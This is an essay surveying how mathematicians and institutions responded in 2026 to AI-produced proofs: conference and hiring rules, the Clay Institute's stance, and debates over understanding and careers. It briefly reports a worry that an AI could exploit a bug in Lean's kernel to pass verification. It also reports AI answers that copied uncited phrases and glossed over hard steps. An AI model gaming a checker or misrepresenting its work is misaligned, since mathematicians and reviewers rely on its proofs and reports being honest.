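According to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, more than 130 people had signed the declaration by the time the article was published. The number of signatories had reached 2,616 by 19 June. The International Mathematical Union, which organises the congress where the Fields Medals are awarded, endorsed the declaration, although its secretary general, Christoph Sorger, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. Leiden University (2026) reports that the journal *Nature* also supported the declaration in an editorial.

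In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman agrees with most of the declaration's values but thinks its recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than to advance those values. The recommendation about peer-reviewed venues may be an example. For some results, Lean is now a better test of correctness than peer review, but it can't do the rest of a referee's job.

The working group wrote about AI as it was in May 2026, and the first threat on its list is a convincing argument that turns out to be wrong. By November the hardest case was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that specialists trusted but nobody could fully explain. The recommendation about human descriptions covers this case, and Alpöge's release would hardly have met it. The advice to politicians under the heading "Don't believe the hype" holds up less well, though it still makes sense for them to consult mathematicians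 before acting on a press release.

There is little sign so far that the declaration has changed how companies release results. OpenAI still published its October papers itself. It promised better citations in future, but it had also taken outside advice, so it is hard to tell how much the declaration influenced that promise.

### Limits on submissions at STOC

Compliance with the declaration was voluntary, but in September the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced rules that authors had to follow. Researchers in this field publish mainly at conferences, and a 99-person committee chooses the papers for STOC.

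STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the committee adopted them because people can now solve important open problems with AI without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee feared that it would receive too many papers to discuss properly, that more of them would be mediocre, and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results.

The simplest rule limits each author to five submissions. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow points out that this may hurt students whose adviser works on many papers, since the adviser could reach the limit.

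STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. In early November the public list from STOC had 1,665. The committee's figures for other conferences show that this growth was not unusual:

| Conference | Subject | Change from 2026 to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | Algorithms | +50% |
| ITCS | Theory of computing | +66% |
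| STOC | Theory of computing | +108% (about 800 to 1,665) |
| ICLR | Machine learning | +200% (20,000 to 60,000) |

If three committee members read each paper, each member would have about 50 papers, compared with 24 for 800 papers. The rules evidently did not keep submissions near their old level, but they may have reduced the number, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them.

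A per-author limit restrains people who write many papers, but not a thousand newcomers who submit one each. The computer vision conference CVPR has a much looser limit of 25 papers per author, but for 2027 it added a rule aimed at newcomers. If none of a paper's authors has had a paper accepted at any of the listed venues, each of them may submit only one such paper. This would address the STOC committee's worry about authors who don't know the field's standards. It would also stop a newcomer from submitting two good papers, though the Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to welcome such people.

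### Names, public papers and videos

STOC also reversed its 2023 decision to hide authors' names from reviewers. The committee wants authors to stand behind their work, and names make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. But a reviewer short of time may give a well-known author the benefit of the doubt.

Every submission is now public, which gives authors a reason to finish a paper before the deadline. Public submission also lets reviewers use AI models to check papers without breaking confidentiality. Fortnow expected some authors to hold papers back. Authors could previously submit early results and extend them before publication, because reviewers were not supposed to build on unpublished work. Now anyone can read a submission and try to extend it first, and AI makes that quicker.

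The most unusual rule, in STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the hardest steps. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. STOC treated a paper as withdrawn if its video had not arrived by 16 November, two weeks after the paper deadline, so fewer than 1,665 papers may be under review.

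The video adds work for the author but little for the committee. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos would run for almost 700 hours, but reviewers don't have to watch any of them. The committee expects them to be most useful when a reviewer suspects that AI wrote a paper its authors do not understand. Making a video takes about a day for an author who can already explain the proof, but someone who submits five papers straight from a model first has to learn all five proofs well enough to talk about them.

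Fortnow worried that reviewers would judge non-native English speakers by their talks, and hoped they would concentrate on the paper. The later instructions make this worry more serious. Production quality won't count, but reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering the paper's technical merits. A good theorem could therefore lose to a weaker one because its presenter was nervous.

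Under the STOC call for papers, the first twelve pages must present the main ideas to readers from the whole field, and the committee may reject an opaque paper without a full review. Huiberts objected that OpenAI's October papers were opaque. STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to say whether the rules have improved the papers or the talks.

### Disclosure and human authors

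STOC allows authors and reviewers to use AI if they disclose any substantial use. Only people can be authors. OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem would have broken this rule because it named the company as its sole author.

Similar rules are common elsewhere. In January 2023 arXiv, the preprint server that most mathematicians use, told authors to report significant use of AI text tools and not to list the tools as authors. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society behind STOC, has a similar policy. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains how this policy replaced a stricter rule at FAccT, another ACM conference. FAccT banned AI-generated text for 2026 and allowed AI help only with grammar, formatting and fluency. For 2027 it allows AI to write content if the authors disclose this and take full responsibility.

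Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, asks what anyone is supposed to do with a disclosure of AI use. As he understands the STOC rules, a paper whose questions and answers all came from AI has the same chance of acceptance as one in which AI only shortened the proofs. This gives authors no reason to lie but seems to make the disclosure useless. Authors are responsible for errors and missing citations however much they used AI, and referees should look for both in every paper.

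Referees can't check everything equally closely, and disclosure of AI use can help them decide where to look. In the second round of First Proof, AI answers copied phrases from earlier papers without citing them and glossed over the hardest steps. A referee who knows that AI wrote a proof can search for those faults first.

Gasarch's point about honesty no longer holds once disclosures of AI use affect decisions. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) expects that if departments use disclosures to judge candidates, people will word them carefully and sometimes misleadingly. Fortnow would prefer every paper to carry a statement, even if it only says that the authors used no AI. Omitting it would then at least break the rules, though nobody can reliably check whether the statement is true.

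### The October meetings

In October, mathematicians began to discuss what their profession should reward besides proofs. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) came from a two-day meeting of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. It recommends placing less value on being the first to prove a result, especially when AI tools could find the argument with little effort. It also recommends that departments give credit for turning an important AI proof into readable mathematics, asking good questions, formalizing mathematics and maintaining shared resources.

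Jaffe and Quinn wanted to reward people who supplied missing proofs, and the Harvard report applies similar reasoning to missing explanations. It also suggests that a paper using a theorem should cite the most helpful account of it, even if it isn't the first.

The report also recommends that departments value independent proofs and partial progress even when an AI result covers the same ground. This would have helped the ChatGPT users who, according to Huiberts, were still writing up their results when OpenAI published its own versions. The report adds that departments may let candidates leave future plans out of their research statements. It gives no reason, but candidates may fear the kind of race that Tao described in September.

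For large collaborations, the report suggests listing who did what, as laboratory scientists do. If a paper does not separate the roles, all its authors should understand it in detail and take responsibility for it, even if software has checked it. A strict version of this rule would have kept Alpöge from publishing his Riemann proof as an ordinary paper in November, because he had not yet mastered large parts of it.

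The report acknowledges that its proposals may temporarily give faculty more work. This is a serious difficulty because the specialists who would have to read and compare explanations are already short of time. They may also disagree about which explanation of a theorem is clearer, whereas it is easy to establish who proved it first.

A week later, on 29 October, the Royal Society in London held the meeting where the audience applauded an accusation of bad faith against AI companies. Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford had organised it in response to the year's events. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that more than 750 people followed it online, and that Green opened by saying a golden age was possible but "much of what we value is under threat".

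The meeting produced no rules, but the society published a summary on 16 November that records a range of views on publishing, recognition and early-career researchers. Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Richard DeMillo, treats it as evidence that institutions now see a danger to the social side of mathematics. In 1979 DeMillo and two colleagues argued that people come to trust theorems by reading, discussing and reusing them, and that formal verification would not replace this process.

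The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences released a report at about the same time. Tao's *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026) quotes its main argument, that people will still have to choose the questions, supply key ideas and judge the results as AI takes over more technical work. The report's priorities include independent verification, access to AI, and changes to how institutions assess research. Access affects fairness because a rule that rewards good use of AI also rewards whoever can afford the best models. The argument that people will remain essential is a forecast that Tsimerman would not accept.

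On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI.

### Three papers per candidate

Hiring committees have the same problem as conference reviewers, with more at stake for the people they judge. AI has made a candidate's paper count much less informative. The count was never a good measure of ability, but it was quick to check, and each paper used to take someone a fair amount of work.

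In November Fortnow drew attention to two guidelines in a statement by a group of theoretical computer scientists. The first is that a committee should consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. The second is that it should test more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand those works, for example by asking for a blackboard talk or a longer technical interview.

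Suppose a committee could score papers out of ten. One candidate has three papers that score 9, 8 and 8. Another has a 9, a 7, a 6 and ten papers that score 3. A committee that counts papers prefers the second candidate by 13 to 3. With the limit, the committee reads only each candidate's best three papers and prefers the first by 25 points to 22. Ten more minor papers would not change that result, so candidates have less reason to produce them, and the committee has time to read what it receives.

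With the limit alone, someone could still generate a hundred papers with AI and submit the best three, so the second guideline is also needed. It takes more work, because specialists have to question every candidate on the shortlist. The July 2026 cutoff also puts students who started in 2026 at a disadvantage, since they can present only three papers, while candidates with long careers can present any number of older ones.

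In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts welcomes the limit and says that much of Europe already uses it. The UK's national assessment of universities considers a limited number of papers, as do the main German and Dutch research funders. The European Research Council allows up to ten. Every hiring committee she has served on asked for three, though only one or two of the jobs she applied for did. She argues that a young researcher who wants these jobs should care only about their best three papers. This experience shows that the limit is practical, but almost all of it dates from before AI could write the papers.

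Fortnow supports the guidelines and asks why it took AI for the field to put quality ahead of quantity. But he doubts the evidence available to committees. As a department head, he asked each candidate for a single paper, and he isn't sure that someone always read it. Alphabetical author lists don't show who did what. Recommendation letters used to help, once the reader allowed for exaggeration, but many now seem to be written by AI. He suggests that an AI interviewer could test how well candidates understand their own papers, but suspects that most departments would be uncomfortable with the idea.

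### The Millennium Prizes

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not changed its prize rules, which require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September, which led to the dispute over credit, the institute said it hoped the work would bring new understanding. In a second statement on 4 December, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), it neither awarded nor refused a prize for the Riemann hypothesis.

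The institute calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and acknowledges that software has verified the proof, but says that the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It wrote its rules when formal verification was much less developed, but maintains that their principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" still hold.

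For most of the prizes' history, mathematicians accepted a long proof by coming to understand it. Lean now lets them accept a proof without understanding it. Mathematicians already accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and if that were enough, only publication and the two-year wait would remain. The December statement suggests that the institute wants more. Under such a strict standard, the computer proof of the four colour theorem might not have won a prize for decades, because it explained so little.

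There is still a good argument for waiting. The institute says it offered the prizes partly to encourage work that deepens human understanding, and a prize for correctness alone would now tend to go to whoever has the most computing power. The money is little incentive for an AI company, since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost more than the prize is worth, but it could matter to a mathematician who spends years on a readable proof. However, the institute has not said whether someone who explains a machine's proof could share the prize. Until it does, the rule delays the reward without giving anyone a clear reason to explain the proof.

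No journal has published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If one does in 2027, the institute could not award the prize before 2029.

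## What mathematicians disagree about

Mathematicians had disagreed since September about whether a verified proof is enough, the question behind the Clay Mathematics Institute's December statement. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself. They wrote that AI companies harm mathematics by using its open problems as a benchmark, and that these companies' goals are "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians. More than 7,000 people signed within a week. Others published replies, and some prominent mathematicians explained why they would not sign.

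Both sides accept the same theorems. They disagree partly about what AI will do next, but mostly about what mathematics is for.

### Whether an unread proof solves a problem

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish logical proofs from intelligible ones. A logical proof is a chain of valid deductions that a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof consists of ideas that people can grasp, explain to each other and reuse. Proofs used to be both, because nobody could write a very complicated valid proof without first having some of the ideas. They think a problem is solved only when it has a proof that is both logical and intelligible. By that standard, OpenAI had answered the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet solved it.

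By the same standard, they hold that an argument full of ideas, such as Thurston's on three-dimensional spaces or Hales's on the Kepler conjecture, is not a solution until its correctness is secure.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede extend the argument to Alpöge's proof. They add that a proof is special because readers can, in principle, check it for themselves. Nobody can check 17 million lines of Lean by reading them, but anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check. They then have to trust software rather than another mathematician.

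Scott Aaronson gives more weight to certainty. On the day of the Riemann announcement, he observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody had yet retracted an AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one had needed retraction. He worried that an AI could exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, but he bet that the proof would stand, and the Lean and Mathlib communities soon agreed. He also wrote that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

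This certainty has become much easier to obtain. Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI took 17 hours to verify its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean. Hales's team needed about 20 work-years to verify its proof of the Kepler conjecture. Cook now uses AI to write formal proofs that check the mathematics in short blog posts.

An unread proof can also be useful. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that mathematicians have spent a century proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Many of these results became unconditional on 20 November, before anyone understood why the hypothesis holds, so "empty triumph" is a poor description. Pagel still finds the truth of the hypothesis almost the least interesting part of the news, because hardly anyone had doubted it. The proof probably contains new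 links between areas of mathematics, but nobody knows where in the code to look for them.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that ideas of proof and understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups took decades and thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it. It is a good precedent for a theorem that no one person understands, but a weaker one for Alpöge's code, because people wrote the classification and could explain their own parts.

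Earlier cases show how long an explanation can take to arrive:

| Result | Answer | First explanation people could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | 1976 | None yet that avoids the computer |
| Robbins conjecture | 1996 | 2001, in Kauffman's notation |
| Jacobian conjecture (false) | 19 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 6 October 2026 | By 19 October 2026 |

On a strict reading of De Toffoli and Duede's standard, the four colour problem is still unsolved after 50 years, though mathematicians don't talk about it that way. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that Appel and Haken's strategy is intelligible and only the case-checking is not. But that would make intelligibility a matter of degree, and it is unclear when an answer becomes a solution. The examples also give reason to doubt that an explanation will always follow an answer. Explanations came within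 days or weeks when the answer was short or specialists already knew the techniques, but neither is true of Alpöge's proof.

Everyone involved agrees on nearly all the facts, including that nobody can yet explain the whole Riemann proof. Whether they call the problem solved depends on what they wanted from a solution.

### Whether people will still have work to do

Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that he did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. Jacob Tsimerman had made a similar forecast at the July congress. Daniel Litt came to this view after betting against it. In March 2025 he mocked predictions that AI would do everyone's job, which led to a bet over whether it could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* (2026), he has conceded the bet.

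Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, assumes that AI will soon be better than people at most or all of mathematics, but still expects a greater need for mathematicians than ever. He asks readers to imagine a computer that lists every possible conjecture in alphabetical order and every proof from the axioms. Given unlimited time, it would prove every theorem. It would be useless in practice, because an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, nearly all of them nonsense. But this machine would achieve the goal of mathematics if that goal were simply to prove theorems, and nobody finds the prospect disturbing.

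Litt then supposes that the machine is very smart, and that it concentrates on questions people find interesting, answers many of them, writes beautiful explanations and asks deep new questions. He thinks mathematicians would still be needed, because the machine would not in itself produce human understanding of its answers.

The argument is sound if people value human understanding for its own sake, as Litt says he assumes. But it does not show that anyone will fund that understanding, since a government that wants only the applications could get those from AI too.

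Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that people cannot govern a world of capable machines if everyone defers to the machines' output, so society needs mathematically trained people throughout industry and government. This is a strong practical reason to pay for teaching mathematics, but a less direct one to pay for research. Braverman also says that the United States has only about 8,000 academic mathematicians and that outsiders seldom seriously complain about their cost. He seems too relaxed about this, given that the White House report used AI in mathematics to argue for moving money away from older institutions. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, goes further than Braverman and predicts that there will be too few people for all the work, in mathematics and in every other industry.

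Jeremy Avigad doubts that AI is close to doing everything. In *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), he argues that AI's solutions have all combined existing techniques, as one would expect from a tireless system that has seen the entire literature. Developers train such systems by rewarding successful attempts, which makes them extremely good at choosing the next step but may not teach them larger strategies.

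Avigad's example, which he credits to Matthew Ballard, is a lecture that Bernhard Riemann gave as a young man in Göttingen. Carl Friedrich Gauss reportedly picked the topic that Riemann had prepared least. In the lecture, Riemann introduced the general idea of a curved space of any dimension, which Einstein needed decades later for general relativity. Avigad says that no training system could have rewarded Riemann's choices, because the benefits were too diffuse and came too late.

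Riemann wasn't trained with such a reward either, so the example doesn't show that a system needs one to have ideas like his. Avigad published his essay on 5 October, the day before OpenAI released its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Dunn called that proof a synthesis of well-known ideas, which fits Avigad's description. But it will be difficult to tell how new Claude's main idea in Alpöge's proof is until specialists have understood the argument.

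David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, thinks proofs were never the hard part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes one of his own best theorems, from a specialised branch of algebra. He knew that it was true and easy to prove as soon as he thought of it. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist, then finding definitions that made it simple to state. One of those definitions later helped him prove a well-known conjecture, and the proof made his reputation. He says that, as the author of the proof, he was a "social parasite" of the better mathematician he had been when he wrote the definitions.

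If Bessis is right, AI has automated the part of the work that mathematicians reward most, but not the more valuable part. He gives no reason, however, why AI could not learn to write good definitions too. Litt agrees that current systems are arguably weaker at building theories, asking questions and explaining. He thinks reorganising the profession around these weaknesses would be unwise, because universities change much more slowly than AI models.

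Mathematicians disagree about what AI will be able to do, and events will settle that question, as they settled Litt's bet. They also disagree about whether people should keep doing mathematics that machines do better. That is a question of values, so no future result can settle it.

### Moving the goalposts

People often mix predictions about AI with judgments about what matters. Aaronson complains of a "shell game" in which someone says AI will never do something and, once it has, picks something else as the real test. Braverman writes in a guest post on Aaronson's blog that "moving the goalposts is our job".

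The two positions are compatible, since Aaronson is talking about predictions while Braverman is talking about what mathematicians find worth doing. Anyone who predicted that AI could not solve a Millennium problem should admit the mistake. But Braverman writes that if somebody learned at noon to turn cheap metals into gold, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the price of gold by dinner. Likewise, a proof is worth less as an achievement once anyone can generate it. The complaint is fair only when someone changes what they value to avoid admitting that a prediction was wrong.

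Braverman also thinks forecasts can do harm. He would rather ask what mathematicians want to happen than what will happen, because he thinks talk of their irrelevance spreads and makes them less willing to act. Michael Harris raises a related objection to Timothy Gowers. In Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*, Harris writes that since 1999 Gowers has been describing a future without human mathematicians, which Gowers considers likely but not pleasant. Harris calls such visions "a political intervention". A forecast can influence what people fund or study, but that doesn't affect whether it is accurate.

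Gowers disagrees with the Fields medallists about values. They wrote that solving problems is only a tool for reaching the main goal, conceptual understanding. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) replies that mathematicians fall along a spectrum, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who want to understand so that they can solve problems. He does not want to tell the second group, or himself, that their temperament is wrong. He had also taken part in the Leiden workshop without signing its declaration, though he writes in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that this was not so much because he disagreed with anything concrete in it.

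The spectrum of motives helps explain why the same news affects people so differently. An unexplained proof leaves a great deal to study for someone who wants to understand the theorem, but someone who wanted to solve the problem themselves has lost that goal.

### Whether expertise could shrink as the literature grows

The medallists' greatest fear is that mass-produced answers could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". Gowers agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by writing down cubes and taking differences:

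1, 8, 27, 64, 125  
7, 19, 37, 61  
12, 18, 24  
6, 6

He found that repeatedly taking differences of consecutive nth powers always leads to a constant, n! = 1 × 2 × … × n, which is 6 for cubes. This did not lead to a proof, but it helped him understand polynomials much better when he later studied them. A child who asked a model for the answer could easily miss that benefit.

Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, tells the fullest story of how such losses might add up. He presented it in August at a meeting at OpenAI, as a future to avoid rather than a prediction. AI becomes better than people at mathematics, and yet progress stalls:

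1. Universities go on rewarding papers, so the best career strategy is to have AI pick conjectures and try to settle them. An author can produce several short, correct papers a day without gaining any expertise.
2. Researchers stop discussing unfinished work, because a model can reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas.
3. Automatic formalization repairs many errors in the literature, but the formal proofs differ from the written ones. Mathematicians can trust the statements of old theorems but not the ideas behind them.
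4. AI takes over conjectures and theories as well, and hardly anyone reads the results or trains students to do so.

Some evidence supports the early steps. Submissions to journals and conferences have risen steeply, and several colleagues told Litt that they no longer discuss work in progress. In some of OpenAI's papers, the formal proof already differs from the written one. Litt also found that questions and answers have declined on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians help one another, though part of that decline began before AI, as people moved to other sites. People who now ask a model may learn just as much, but other readers no longer benefit from the exchange.

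Litt adds that companies waste effort by solving the same problems. An example came later, on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture concerns the permanent of an n × n table of numbers, which is like the determinant but without minus signs. For a 2 × 2 table, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. Valiant conjectured that the number of steps needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n.

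Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the results. Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of about e^(c(ln n)^(4/3)) steps for some constant c, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n, because n^k equals e^(k ln n). Anthropic's bound is stronger, so OpenAI's proof is valuable only for any different ideas it contains.

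The last step of Litt's story is the least certain, because nobody has measured mathematical expertise. Answers are arriving faster. Using Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, Pagel counts about three solutions to famous problems a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 claimed solutions in 2026, all with AI. The 13 include a proposed theory of quantum gravity, which is not a theorem. A faster supply of proofs does not necessarily mean that understanding is shrinking, since specialists explained some of the year's results quickly, but the backlog of unexplained proofs can grow even if people work as hard as before.

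In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson still considers the results valuable, because mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in OpenAI's October papers if they understood them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave that work to AI too. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, arguing in part that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson thinks this is as if G. H. Hardy had responded to page after page of new formulas from the self-taught Ramanujan by asking who had requested them. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Ramanujan joined Hardy in Cambridge and worked with him to explain such results.

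In *Care for a little more AI?* (2026), the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin says that the best models are far better than he is at many mathematical tasks. He expects solutions to problems with urgent applications to do a lot of good, but asks whether other parts of mathematics need so many AI proofs.

### What to reward instead of theorems

If proofs are no longer good evidence of understanding, departments need some other evidence. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes what he calls a motivated explanation. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, contrasts it with a proof:

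| | Proof | Motivated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Come at the start | Come once the reader has seen the problem they address |
| False steps | Not allowed | Often useful, if the explanation then corrects them |
| Purpose | Shows why a theorem is true | Also shows why it is the right theorem to ask about |

For the Jacobian conjecture, Alpöge's post gave readers formulas to check, and Tao's account showed them where such formulas could come from.

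Sanderson wants new explanations like these to earn the credit that proofs of open problems have earned. He admits that this would raise the status of work like his own, though his income does not depend on universities. He also admits that "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." His practical test is whether the reader can see where each new idea came from. Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a guide to the whole subject, and said that a Fields Medal had made him freer to take on such work. Sanderson thinks nobody should need a medal to have that freedom.

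Litt's smart machine shows a serious weakness in the proposal. If AI can write beautiful explanations, people can submit them without understanding them, as they now do with proofs, and there is no program to check explanations. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, would avoid this by judging the person as well as the text, with departments relying more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring when they hire people and train students. They also want the profession to give up its "ownership culture", in which priority and publication records decide careers, and to value communication, deep understanding and judgment instead. Their approach takes more of the specialists' time, but an applicant cannot easily use a model to hold a conversation for them.

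Tao described a broader aim in a public lecture at the California Institute of Technology on 9 October. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) uses "Math 1.0" to mean mathematics as it used to be, and blames the subject's present condition on too much emphasis on having AI solve open problems. In "Math 2.0", AI would help to sustain the mathematical community and the understanding that people need to apply mathematics well. Departments could use this goal to judge schemes for awarding jobs, though it is not itself such a scheme.

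A third proposal is to care less about credit. Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026) argue in *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era* that mathematicians had begun to measure themselves by publications, citations and awards long before AI threatened them. In their view, relying on creativity or taste as special human strengths doesn't help, because it still makes a person's worth depend on beating a machine. They compare mathematicians to palaeontologists, who may need great imagination to find a fossil but did not create it. A theorem would be just as true and as worth understanding if someone or something else had found it first.

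This view may comfort an anxious mathematician, but it would be easier for someone with a permanent job to adopt, and it does not help a department choose which of 200 applicants to hire. It also conflicts at a deeper level with Braverman's view that a theorem's significance comes from the value people assign to it. Karthik C. S. and colleagues think a good theory is valuable because it reveals a unity that was already there, and neither checking proofs in Lean nor building a better AI model could settle this disagreement.

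### Morale

Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, about 150 students, postdocs and professors gathered at the University of California, Berkeley, to hear Ken Ono, who had left academia for the company Axiom Math. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that he told them they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed, and added, "You need to brace." The angry, frustrated audience interrupted every slide with questions. The magazine's reporter found grief, confusion and fear in much of what mathematicians were writing online, along with some optimism.

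Established researchers also describe mixed feelings. In April, before any of the famous results, Bessis said he was happy but also puzzled, worried and sad, and nostalgic for a way of life he had already left. Aaronson wrote in September that he no longer had any idea what to tell his graduate students about their careers. His 13-year-old daughter joked that she had perhaps two more weeks to become a mathematician. Gowers runs a group in Cambridge that has tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. He says language models have removed one of the main reasons for the group's work, though he still finds the question interesting.

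Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher in India, wrote on 2 December that he was both excited and afraid. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he says that he has always done mathematics for enjoyment and is especially happy when an idea seems new. He has used AI heavily in a few of his papers and says he can feel the difference. He fears that brilliant results will pile up while fewer people have the motivation, opportunity or ability to understand them.

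Avigad takes a more positive view of the same discussions. People at a meeting of science and technology start-ups were surprised to hear that he found mathematicians' responses generally positive and encouraging. Neither he nor Quanta Magazine's reporter counted the responses, so both may be right about what they read. The essays come from people who chose to write them, many of whom have secure jobs, and there seems to be no survey comparing mathematicians' morale before and after 2026. The anger at Berkeley and Sadhukhan's worries fit Avigad's remark at the congress in July that mathematicians early in their careers were the most anxious.

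## How far the comparison with Go holds

Mathematicians worried about their future can look to Go and chess, whose players have already faced something similar. Go professionals still compete for large prizes ten years after AlphaGo, and chess players have lived with stronger machines for almost thirty years. Whether this should comfort mathematicians depends on how similar mathematics is to these games.

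### Who makes the comparison

Some people use the games only to mark the moment when machines pulled ahead. In a September statement about Navier–Stokes, quoted by De Toffoli and Duede, Tristan Buckmaster wrote, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, instead uses AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, and expects people to remember the Riemann proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them. The parallel is loose, because anyone watching Lee's game could see Move 37 and try it themselves, while nobody can yet follow the Riemann proof to the end.

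Others compare the technology. Google DeepMind (2026) lists mathematical reasoning among the fields to which it has applied AlphaGo's approach. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, a retrospective for a class at Cornell, Dean (2026) agrees that AlphaGo led to AlphaProof, one of the systems behind DeepMind's silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Dean doubts that it led to AlphaEvolve, despite the name. A shared method would help explain why machines became good at both Go and mathematics, but not how people will respond.

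Strogatz (2026), in *Wimbledon, the U.S. Open, and the future of mathematics*, uses tennis to discuss manners and access in mathematics. He compares Buckmaster to Wimbledon, with its white clothes and etiquette, and says AI could make research more like the U.S. Open, which is brasher but lets more people in. He likes both tournaments, but neither has had to recover from a machine beating its best players, as professional Go has.

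A few people draw conclusions about the future from what happened in Go and chess. Lantz interviewed Morse, a Go teacher, about Shin Jin-seo's win over KataGo and came away more optimistic, because a superhuman program had become part of a shared project and made Go more beautiful. Morse expects AI in other fields to become as good as KataGo is at Go someday, though not soon in most of them. *On chess and mathematics* (Haggstrom, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Lantz. Haggstrom, a mathematician and Swedish national master at chess, thinks chess has survived superhuman programs in excellent condition, but for reasons that will not help mathematics.

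### "Keep playing"

De Toffoli and Duede see some merit in the argument that perhaps mathematicians should keep proving theorems, since chess and Go players kept playing. They cite the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who distinguishes the aim of a game from the purpose of playing it. In the party game Twister, the aim is to be the last player who hasn't fallen over, but people play to have fun, and the first to fall may have the most. Go is more serious, but someone who loses a well-played game has still achieved something, and a program that wins more often doesn't diminish that achievement.

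By this reasoning, a mathematician could spend a year on a theorem that AI has already proved without wasting the time. But a game is easier to repeat than a discovery. Shin can start a new game tomorrow without knowing who will win, whereas once the Riemann hypothesis is proved, nobody else can be the first to prove it.

Mathematicians care a great deal about being first. *Quo Vadis, Mathematics?* (Szegedy, 2026) compares their work to exploring a wilderness, where explorers most respect whoever climbs a mountain that defeated earlier explorers, and admire the heroic effort more than the map. Szegedy also remembers finishing school in Hungary, after mathematics contests had taken up much of his youth. He felt free for two hours, then sad for days because he had nothing left to train for. Go players did not face that kind of ending after AlphaGo, because their tournaments continued.

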